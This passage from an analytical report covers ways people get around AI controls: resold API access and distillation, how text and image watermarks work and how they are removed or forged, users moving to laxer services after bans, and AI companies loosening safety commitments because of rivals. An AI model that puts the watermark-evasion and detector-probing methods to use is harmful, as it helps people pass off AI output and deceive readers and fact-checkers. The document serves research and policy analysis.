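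Relay prices roughly indicate cost. If bans and identity checks made accounts scarce, relays should charge more. Qian's discounts of 70–90% date from after the ID checks began, which suggests the checks had not yet made much difference. But a relay that substitutes a cheaper model can keep its price low even when real Claude accounts are hard to get.

The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This resembles the hidden safeguard that Anthropic dropped from Fable in June, and it has the same drawback for wrongly suspected customers. It may also fail against the distillers, who, according to the advisory, already run quality checks to detect such defences.

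### Whether attackers gain anything new

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026, which it described in a November 24 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software, which they combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

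The NCSC found that these tools made attackers faster, more thorough and more persistent, but gave the typical attacker no new kind of capability. The weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The NCSC had less reason to exaggerate than a company selling protection, although its job includes warning organisations to improve their security.

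Relays existed long before September, so the timing of the rise suggests that the hacking software contributed more than resold access did. The NCSC also doesn't separate attacks that used resellers from those that used open-weight models. An attacker who lost a relay account could often switch to an open-weight model, which would be the biggest setback on tasks where the closed model is much better.

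The conclusion that attackers gain only speed may not hold for long. In early December the NCSC warned in another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

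## Removing watermarks and provenance labels

If a relay customer's request actually reaches Claude, the answer contains Anthropic's watermark, because the mark is added while the model writes. Bans and identity checks control who uses a model. Marks matter later, when someone presents a generated essay as their own or a generated picture as a photograph. To hide the origin, that person has to remove the mark or stop a detector from finding it.

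### Three kinds of mark

Provenance metadata is a signed note attached to a file. Claude's files use C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The signature lets anyone check who issued the note and whether someone has altered it since, but doesn't stop people from deleting it. Many notes also disappear without anyone trying to remove them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says this can happen when someone converts a file, saves it again or takes a screenshot. Most large social media platforms also strip some or all metadata from uploads, according to the technology writer 科技小蘑菇 (2026), in *谷歌撤下最后一道护栏*.

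A second kind of mark is part of the picture itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels as a model generates it, and a matching detector looks for the resulting pattern. The changes are too faint to see, and they remain when someone copies or screenshots the picture. SynthID also marks video and sound. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reports that Google assumed people would attack any widely used detection method, so the company treated resistance to tampering as a basic requirement.

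Text is harder to watermark than images. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) explains that images contain a lot of noise the eye can't see, whereas readers would notice almost any change to a sentence. A text watermark therefore uses the model's choices between words that would work equally well. Hundreds of these choices together can form a statistical pattern, though no single one reveals the watermark.

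### Counting green words

The simplest version of this idea comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues' *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model writes each word, a program uses the preceding word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so readers see no favourite words. (Real systems work on tokens, which can be parts of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

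Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green words. A person who writes without the key will land on green words only by chance. The detector measures how far the count exceeds chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words in the text, g is the number of those that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The numerator is how far the number of green words exceeds the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

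If half the vocabulary is on each green list, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A watermarked text with 130 green words would have a z-score of 30 divided by 7.1, or 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

If someone replaces half the words with unmarked text, the 100 remaining words contain about 65 green ones, and the 100 new words contain about 50 by chance. The expected total is 115, so z falls to 2.1. About one unmarked text in 60 scores at least that high. A university that used 2.1 as its threshold and checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 170 of them. With a threshold of 4.2, it would probably flag none of them but would usually miss the half-rewritten text.

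Length works in the opposite direction, because the surplus grows faster than the chance fluctuations:

| Text | Words | Expected green words | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked, unedited | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Watermarked, half replaced | 200 | 115 | 2.1 |
| Watermarked, unedited | 50 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| Watermarked, half replaced | 800 | 460 | 4.2 |

Replacing half of a watermarked text weakens the evidence of the watermark as much as cutting the text to a quarter of its length. A long report can therefore still have a detectable watermark after heavy editing, while a social media post may be too short to have one even before it is edited.

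The figure of 2.1 is close to the best case for the detector because it assumes that the replaced words form one block. Each word's green list depends on the word before it, so scattered replacements also make the scores of the unedited words that follow them unreliable.

### How Claude's watermark differs

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, while SynthID-Text changes only how the program draws a word from them. The program would normally use a random number to choose between, say, "overcast" and "grey", but with SynthID-Text it uses the key and the few preceding words instead.

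The program chooses each word through a tournament. It draws many candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times. It uses the key to give each candidate scores that look random, and higher-scoring candidates knock out lower-scoring ones until one is left. At any point in a text, the key makes a particular word more likely to win, but over many texts each word is chosen about as often as it would be without the watermark. The detector calculates the scores of the words in a text and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

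Anthropic says its internal tests found that the watermark had no effect on Claude's content, creativity or readability. Google compared users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary Gemini answers and found no significant difference. If the watermark made Claude's writing worse, even people with nothing to hide would have a reason to remove it.

SynthID-Text has the same weakness as the green-list method, because words that someone else chose carry none of the signal. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Sebastian Raschka, who teaches how language models work, notes that rewriting may make the text worse. An editor without the key doesn't know which words carry the pattern, so they have to change many words to remove it reliably. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*,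 Omidi, Dong and Wang report a separate weakness in the tournament's scoring.

The watermark is also weaker where the model has little choice of words. After "2 + 2 =", for example, the only sensible answer is usually "4". Code and factual passages therefore carry a weaker watermark than essays or marketing copy, so text watermarks are of little use for tracing malware or technical instructions. They work best for detecting long, freely worded prose that someone is passing off as human writing.

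### A worldwide rollout

Anthropic was one of about 190 signatories to the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. Its new models must mark their output from launch. Providers had until December 2, 2026 to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Anthropic now lists 18 models with some form of marking, going back to Sonnet 4.5. The marks also apply to text from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud versions of the models, with gaps for a few older models.

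Raschka asked why a company would apply a European rule to everyone when it could watermark text only for European users. Someone replied that when Claude writes a text, Anthropic can't know whether it will end up in the EU. Raschka still found the rule very strict, and suggested that whoever brings the text into Europe should be responsible for it.

Honest users have reasons to object to such broad marking. If a company writes a press release in French and has Claude translate it, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word. Proofreading leaves a much weaker mark, often too weak to detect. Axios pointed out that communications teams could end up with an AI signature on documents that people drafted.

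Users can still avoid text watermarks by choosing a different model. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was concentrating on marking images and audio, not text. Google has released SynthID-Text to other developers, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes how it works with open-weight models. But whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to turn the watermark on.

### Attempts to break SynthID for images

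In April 2026 a developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark, and published the code. The developer said the method could remove the watermark from generated images or add it to others, and that developing it took 200 images made with Google's Gemini and a lot of free time.

Weatherbed's article in The Verge, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, concluded "Kind of, but not really." Aloshdenny admitted being unable to delete the SynthID watermark. At best, the method could confuse the detector enough that it failed to find the watermark. Google said it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks".

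Google's and Aloshdenny's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Google denied that the tool removes watermarks systematically, so it may still work sometimes, and Aloshdenny claimed only to have fooled the detector. Fooling the detector is enough for someone spreading a fake photograph, even if the watermark is still there. The tool's practical effect depends on how often it works on ordinary pictures. No success rate was included in Google's statement or Aloshdenny's admission, and Weatherbed had not tried the tool.

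Later hands-on tests partly support Google's view that SynthID is robust. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) found that the watermark survived ordinary edits but not regeneration of the picture by another AI model. A model can redraw the scene without reproducing the faint pixel pattern that forms the watermark. If the second model adds its own watermark, the new picture will still be identifiable as AI-generated, but the watermark will indicate the second model as its origin.

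Google DeepMind (2023) said at SynthID's launch that the tool "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations". Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada later built UnMarker, a general remover that requires no knowledge of how a particular watermark works. The university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* calls it the first practical, universal tool of its kind. The headline is too strong, because it assumes that everyone who makes a deepfake will use a removal tool.

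### Why no mark survives every attacker

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Hanlin Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect such attacks. It calls a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the output significantly worse, and proves that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a changed version is still a good answer to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to almost any other. Such an attacker can move step by step to what is practically a random choice among all the good answers. That choice is unlikely to carry the watermark, because a watermark that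 covered more than a small share of good answers would make the detector flag a great deal of unwatermarked work. The attack works even if the attacker knows nothing about the key or the type of watermark.

Defenders can dispute the proof's assumptions for particular material. It is fairly easy to judge whether a product description still reads well after hundreds of small changes, but much harder to tell whether a long technical argument is still correct. The proof doesn't apply if few good answers exist or if small changes can't turn one into another. But a text watermark has few choices to work with in those cases, so the exceptions don't help its designers much. The assumption that quality can be judged becomes more realistic every year, because better AI models can do the judging.

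Goedecke claims in the title of his essay that text watermarks will always be trivial to remove, which goes further than the theorem. An attack can be possible but still require more time, computing power or skill than most people will put into it. In practice, Goedecke is nearly right about text, because a student can have a model that doesn't watermark its output reword an essay in seconds. Removing image watermarks was still far from trivial in mid-2026, judging by Aloshdenny's difficulties.

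### Selling removal before there was a mark

Products for removing Claude's text watermark existed before the watermark did. A website called *Claude Watermark Cleaner* was online by late August 2025, about a year before Anthropic announced the watermark. The site claimed to remove hidden characters, statistical patterns and "Constitutional AI markers", supposedly left by the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. It told students and professionals they needed such a tool to avoid detection, and said thousands of people already used it.

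The site offered no evidence that these marks existed. Its optional tools removed dashes and tidied spaces, which might change how style-analysis software scores a text but would leave a statistical watermark almost untouched. People selling removers believed that companies hid characters in text, and a month before the announcement, Goedecke also suspected "quiet Unicode trickery" by OpenAI and Anthropic.

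The 2025 cleaner was aimed at AI detectors, which schools and employers were already using, and at people's fear of being caught, since there was no watermark to respond to. A detector such as Pangram doesn't have Anthropic's key, so it looks for habits of style, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". Tools often called "humanizers" rewrite text to disguise those habits. A humanizer that replaces enough words will also weaken a watermark, whether or not its maker intended that.

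Buyers can't easily tell a tool that rewrites text thoroughly from a cleaner that doesn't work. Anthropic now makes its watermark detector available to eligible organisations, including regulators, the police, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, but a student who has paid for a removal can't check the result. Passing a style detector doesn't show that the watermark is gone, because that detector checks only how the text is written. Sellers can therefore keep making money from tools that do nothing to the watermark.

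Unlike invisible watermarks, visible logos such as the one on Sora videos can be checked by eye, so anyone can see whether they have been removed. In August 2026 Google stopped requiring its visible mark. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the invisible SynthID mark would stay. According to 科技小蘑菇, Gemini users had ranked removing the visible mark among their ten most wanted features in a survey. Google's Josh Woodward called the change a fix for a "papercut". The option doesn't work in countries whose laws require a visible mark.

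Google's decision to drop its logo ended the market for removing it, but also took away the only mark that ordinary viewers could see. They now won't think to check a picture unless they already suspect it. The logo had also been a small obstacle to people who wanted to deceive others but wouldn't bother to crop it out.

### Forged marks and false alarms

If people can add SynthID to other pictures, as Aloshdenny claims to be able to do, they can discredit a genuine photograph by making it look AI-generated. Text watermarks can be forged too. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev learned enough about several text watermarks from a model's answers to imitate or remove them, with an average success rate above 80% and for less than $50. They attacked earlier schemes, so the figures don't carry over to Claude's version.

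Someone could put a genuine AI mark on a photograph of a real event without forging anything, by passing the photograph through an AI editor. The mark would be accurate only in the sense that AI had processed the file.

Detectors also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials don't prove that all five images were untouched by AI, but a fact-checker who relied on the detector could have accused a politician of faking a real photograph.

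Earlier errors came from Gemini, the chatbot that Google had put between users and the detector. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a picture that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI tools, but in a third test it reported that Google's AI had not made the image. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that Gemini could miss a real SynthID mark if the user had uploaded an unmarked picture earlier in the same chat. Its staff reproduced the error with different files and suspected that the chatbot, not the watermark, was at fault.

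On October 7 Google opened a separate detector to the public. Kohli (2026) says in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that it can also recognise content from industry partners' tools. It covers four companies and doesn't allow bulk queries, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

Whatever Google's reason for limiting queries, the limit can help protect watermarks from removal. Anyone who can check thousands of altered pictures can keep adjusting a removal tool until the detector finds nothing, much as attackers learn from which prompts a classifier blocks. Anthropic's restricted access gives people trying to remove watermarks even less to learn from, but it also prevents most readers from checking a suspicious text. Goedecke expects the EU to eventually require free checking for every citizen, which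 would make that trade-off harder to avoid.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, by Tamim and Khan (2026), tests watermarks as evidence and concludes that they are not ready for forensic use. A false alarm in a disciplinary hearing can lead to a student losing a degree, which is much more serious than losing an argument on a forum. Detectors that are adequate for sorting suspicious pictures may therefore still be unfit to decide such a case by themselves.

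### What the law forbids

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on providers, who must add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text, using methods that are robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The article exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. People who publish deepfakes professionally must also disclose that the content is artificial, even if the file has lost its mark.

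The code of practice adds detail for companies that sign it. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes a requirement for two layers of marking and a 200-token threshold for text. Two layers make sense for images because a screenshot destroys the metadata but usually leaves the watermark in the pixels. Plain text copied from a chat window has no file to carry metadata, so it depends on the watermark alone. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the article doesn't itself forbid users from removing a machine-readable mark.

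China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, go further. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content, as well as hidden labels in file metadata. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels, and nobody may supply tools or services for others to do so. A developer in China who released a tool like Meyer's would risk breaking that rule, though it is arguable whether an editor who removes a label for convenience does so "maliciously". A provider may lawfully supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

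California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. It applies to publicly available systems with more than a million monthly users. The disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

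This gives companies that build products on someone else's model a strong reason to leave the marks on. It is less effective for open-weight models, because revoking a licence doesn't disable a downloaded copy and the developer may never find out who changed it. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment, AB 853, also forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping certain provenance data from the content they distribute.

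Tamim and Khan argue that the European and Californian robustness requirements rest on an untested assumption. The requirements apply only as far as is feasible, which partly answers this objection, since a provider can comply without a mark that survives every attack. But this also makes compliance weak evidence that a mark is hard to remove. China's ban on removal tools doesn't depend in the same way on how robust the marks are. Authorities can enforce it against people who advertise removal services, but it will do much less to stop someone who runs foreign software at home.

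### What marks do against careless users

In July 2026 a picture that seemed to show US Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in it and confirmed that it was fake (eWeek, *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, 2026). The watermark had survived repeated screenshots. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* called the case SynthID's first major success in practice.

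Whoever made the picture either didn't know about the watermark or didn't bother to remove it, and the people who shared it had no reason to try. One case doesn't show how often watermarks are left in place, but the number of marked files makes further cases likely. gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) reports that the 180 billion files include content from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia. Most of those files are presumably harmless, and their makers have no motive to remove the watermarks.

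Detecting a mark lets a fact-checker reach a firm answer faster than studying hands and shadows, but it doesn't undo the harm, since many people had already seen the McConnell picture. Finding no mark is much weaker evidence. The picture may be real, or its maker may have used an unmarked model or removed the mark. As careful deceivers learn to do this, fact-checkers will be able to infer even less about their pictures from a missing mark.

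Cameras can also use provenance metadata to prove that a picture is real. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a signed record to photographs that notes any AI edits. A forger gains nothing by stripping the record from a genuine photograph, and a photographer who wants to be believed has a reason to keep it. The approach is useful only if platforms preserve the record and viewers don't assume that every photograph without one is fake, which would be unfair to people with older cameras.

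## Moving to services with fewer restrictions

Someone who doesn't want a watermark in their text can use a model that doesn't add one. Similarly, when a service becomes stricter in other ways, some users switch to a laxer one. Economists call this substitution. It gives the laxer service a commercial reason to stay lax and the stricter one a reason to loosen its restrictions.

A restriction can reduce harm even if some people leave, because others accept the new rules, give up, or end up with a worse tool. Researchers can count posts and traffic from users who move to a rival site, but they have no trace of those who lose interest. Published cases therefore probably make moving look more common than it is. Most of these cases involve sexual images, including deepfakes (fake pictures or videos of real people).

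### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image generator, after filtering adult material out of the training data. According to Fortune (2022), the founder said the company had to block either images of children or pornographic ones. Users complained, partly because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI said it had "listened to our users" and made the filter less aggressive, though it still removed adult content.

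Dissatisfied users could keep using version 1 instead of switching to a rival. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) put downloads of version 1.5 at over 3 million a month, about two years after its successor came out.

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched the model-sharing site Civitai for three sexual terms. They got 128 results for Stable Diffusion 2, at least 179,345 for Stable Diffusion 1 and at least 300,000 for SDXL, Stability AI's 2023 model. They report a strong association between filtered training data and less sexual use.

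Their figures also suggest that people avoided version 2 for almost everything. They counted 186 sexual models built on it, about one for every five non-sexual models, which implies fewer than 1,000 of the latter. The same calculation gives about 75,000 non-sexual models for version 1. Sexual models made up a smaller share for version 2, so the filter probably had some effect, but most of the gap in search results reflects version 2's general unpopularity.

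Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI went back to training on sexual material with SDXL. They infer this from how people used the model, since its technical report gave no details about such material.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Most files on Civitai are adapters, which modify a larger image model so it can draw a particular style, character or person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 221,304 adapters and found that about 15% imitated specific people.

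In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Volunteers had organised on Discord to copy them to Hugging Face, and gave the copies names such as "Test model" to hide what the files were for. A separate website let people look up a deleted model and find its copy. 404 Media found more than 5,000 copies using this website and Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted files.

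That is about a tenth of the deleted models. The real share could be higher, because people may have kept private copies or used other hosts. But Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reported that volunteers could not back up thousands of models, and that one creator said the removal hurt. The volunteers' website made the surviving copies easy to find, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

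Civitai had already tightened its rules on other sexual content on April 23. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examines 23,947 image models advertised for uses that major hosting sites prohibit or restrict. It reports a burst of new listings on CivArchive, an archive site, the day after the April change, and calls this a mass migration.

It is more accurate to say that models were copied to CivArchive than that they moved there, because CivArchive lists models from other sites and a listing doesn't mean that the creator left Civitai. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Most creators seem to have stayed, probably because Civitai still allowed much of what they made. Only 935 of the models in the study imitated real people.

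Archives weaken bans by keeping removed models available. Wang and colleagues found that Civitai had removed 12% of the models they identified on CivArchive, and people could still get all of these. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) puts the figure at 63% for models that users of the forum 4chan shared through an archive. The 4chan figure is probably higher because people have more reason to share an archive link once the original has gone.

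### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. By November 2023 it hosted 43,000 sexual videos with more than 1.5 billion views, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The site closed in early May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

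Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for effects of the House vote and the closure on three other sites. For each section that carried deepfakes, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other pornography sections on the same site. They weighted those sections so that the average followed the deepfake section's activity before the vote. They then estimated the combined effect of the two events from any gap that opened afterwards.

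| Site and section | Average weekly posts compared with the control | Result of the statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI and fakes | +737 | Significant |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | Significant |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | Not significant |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | Not significant |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Strongest result possible with so few comparison sections, but a one-in-ten chance of arising at random |

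Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved to other sites and did not fall overall. Their study gives good evidence that deepfake activity did not collapse on these sites. The evidence that people came from MrDeepfakes is weaker, because the study didn't follow individual users. Image and video generators were also improving during these months, which could have increased AI posts relative to other pornography even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

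MrDeepfakes focused mainly on celebrities, so if its users had moved, celebrity posts should have risen elsewhere. Celebrity posts fell on Website B, and most of the 4chan requests seemed to concern private individuals. Website A was the closest replacement, since its deepfake section accepts only deepfakes of people with some public profile. But activity there began to rise in mid-March, well before the vote and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the US law or responded to new British rules.

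### Companion chatbots and Grok

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. After several lawsuits alleging that it endangered children, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25, according to Fortune (2025). It limited under-18s to two hours a day in the meantime and introduced age checks.

Teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and small developers advertised to them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) quotes Dennis Colley, who launched a rival called HereHaven in January: "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Colley said HereHaven's core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Another developer said that users arrived from Character.AI communities "almost immediately".

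Some teenagers clearly moved, but these accounts don't show how many. Developers have a commercial interest in describing their sites as popular, and Sherwood News notes that the traffic tracker Similarweb doesn't report under-18s separately. Others may have stayed on Character.AI, where teenagers can still make videos and stories, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Those who left may have less protection on small platforms that regulators hardly notice.

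The evidence about Grok is more limited. In late December 2025 people began using its image editor on a large scale to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and Grok's developer restricted the feature in January. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That averages about 11,400 an hour, more than the peak of 7,751 an hour that Kamachee and colleagues cite, so the two estimates must differ in what was counted or in the method used.

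Neither estimate shows what users did after the restriction. Cui and colleagues collected their 4chan data from January 27 to March 8, so they have no earlier period for comparison. The people in their study relied heavily on open-weight models. The Stable Diffusion family produced over 40% of the deepfake images, and Alibaba's Wan produced about two-thirds of the videos. Grok's rules don't affect those models. But Grok's editor was easy to use, and many people who misused it might not have bothered to install an image generator.

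### Italy's ChatGPT block

People can also keep using a restricted service by disguising their location. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses the block to study programmers' work and people's efforts to get around the restriction.

The study compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after the block. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of their software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days, about half the usual rate of 2.4%. The drop had disappeared within the next few business days. Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, an anonymity network, rose in Italy compared with other EU countries.

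Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers briefly lost time finding ways around the block. That is plausible, but the evidence that productivity fell is narrow. Total activity on GitHub did not fall measurably, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect. Releases are also rare, and a programmer who postpones one by two days has lost little work.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available throughout the block, so the study can't show what would happen if programmers lost all AI tools. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that VPN searches rose during the block and returned to their earlier level when it ended. The block therefore probably caused the rise, but search data doesn't show how many people used a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

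### How a rival can loosen a careful company's rules

Companies' safety policies sometimes depend on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

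As with capability gain, the reasoning is that a strict filter inconveniences honest users and prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But each company may treat the others' rules as its baseline. One lax release could then lower standards across the industry, even if every other company stayed slightly stricter than the most lax one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection. It reviewed the policies of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment partly answers that complaint, but OpenAI would still judge whether its conditions had been met.

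Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. But a promise to pause alone matters most when rivals carry on, and Anthropic now gives that situation as a reason not to stop. Before the change, Stelling and colleagues had scored Anthropic's policy highest of the 12, at only 34%.

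The strength of the companies' argument depends on the harm. Someone planning a biological attack needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so a careful company may achieve little by being strict alone. Strictness can do more against casual misuse, because many people won't search for another tool. Kamachee and colleagues make this point about deepfakes, arguing that barriers reduce harm even when other developers have already released unprotected models.

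### Pressure on payment firms, hosts and other suppliers

Competing AI services often depend on the same suppliers, so one supplier's rules can affect several services at once. In 2023, Civitai came under pressure through the company that supplied its computing power. Civitai began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, though 404 Media could still generate sexual images of other celebrities. Civitai later said it had found a potential new partner.

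Payment firms had a larger effect. Civitai's card processor withdrew in May 2025. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that it would soon accept cryptocurrency and bank payments. Two days after that notice first appeared, *Policy Update* (2025) announced the ban on content depicting real people and said it was required for talks with specialist payment companies to continue. According to Maiberg, Civitai also partly blamed new laws.

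Many creators then moved their models to a rival, Tensor.Art. In July, Tensor.Art also gave in to pressure from payment processors and "temporarily" restricted pornography and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

This kind of pressure also blocks legitimate uses. Civitai's ban covered even family-friendly pictures of public figures, and the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin that people could have used for satire. The pressure doesn't affect people who don't need the payment firm. The volunteers who copied Civitai's models were building an archive and had no business that a card company could cut off. Creators who do want money can sell through sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi. Of the outside links that Wang and colleagues found in model descriptions, 43% went to paid-access sites like these.

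A model's developer can also put pressure on the sites that run it. In July 2025 Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site's own image generator would stop offering Stability AI's core models. Copies on users' computers still worked. Similarly, app stores can remove a phone app, but not a website or a model that someone has already downloaded.

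Hosting companies can do more about the archives. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of CivArchive's files to 424 Hugging Face accounts. Hugging Face could search for copies of deleted models by their digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Uploaders could defeat an exact fingerprint match by altering each file slightly, but many were using software that copied Civitai's models in batches, and a match would catch any file they left unchanged. Yet Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

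## Avoiding AI rules and chip controls

A company that objects to a law may be able to arrange its business so that the law doesn't apply. This is called regulatory arbitrage, and much of it is lawful. The trade in AI chips involves both arbitrage and smuggling, in which people break the rules and hide it.

Arbitrage usually starts when a government makes a rule and some companies look for an arrangement it doesn't cover instead of complying. The government then usually either tolerates the arrangement or extends the rule to cover it, and companies can respond again.

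The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In April 2025 the department required a licence for H20 exports too. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

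According to *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), governments have to weigh two effects of differing national rules. Companies can exploit the differences (arbitrage), but they also have to deal with many sets of requirements (fragmentation). Countries with similar interests may therefore agree on common rules, but Lancieri expects rivalry over AI to make such agreements difficult.

### Withholding, moving and restructuring

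A company can avoid a rule by keeping its product out of places where the rule applies. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle pictures as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main concern was data protection law, not the AI Act. Withholding a product puts pressure on European governments, because local businesses lose a tool that competitors elsewhere can use, but it doesn't expose Europeans to an unregulated version of the product.

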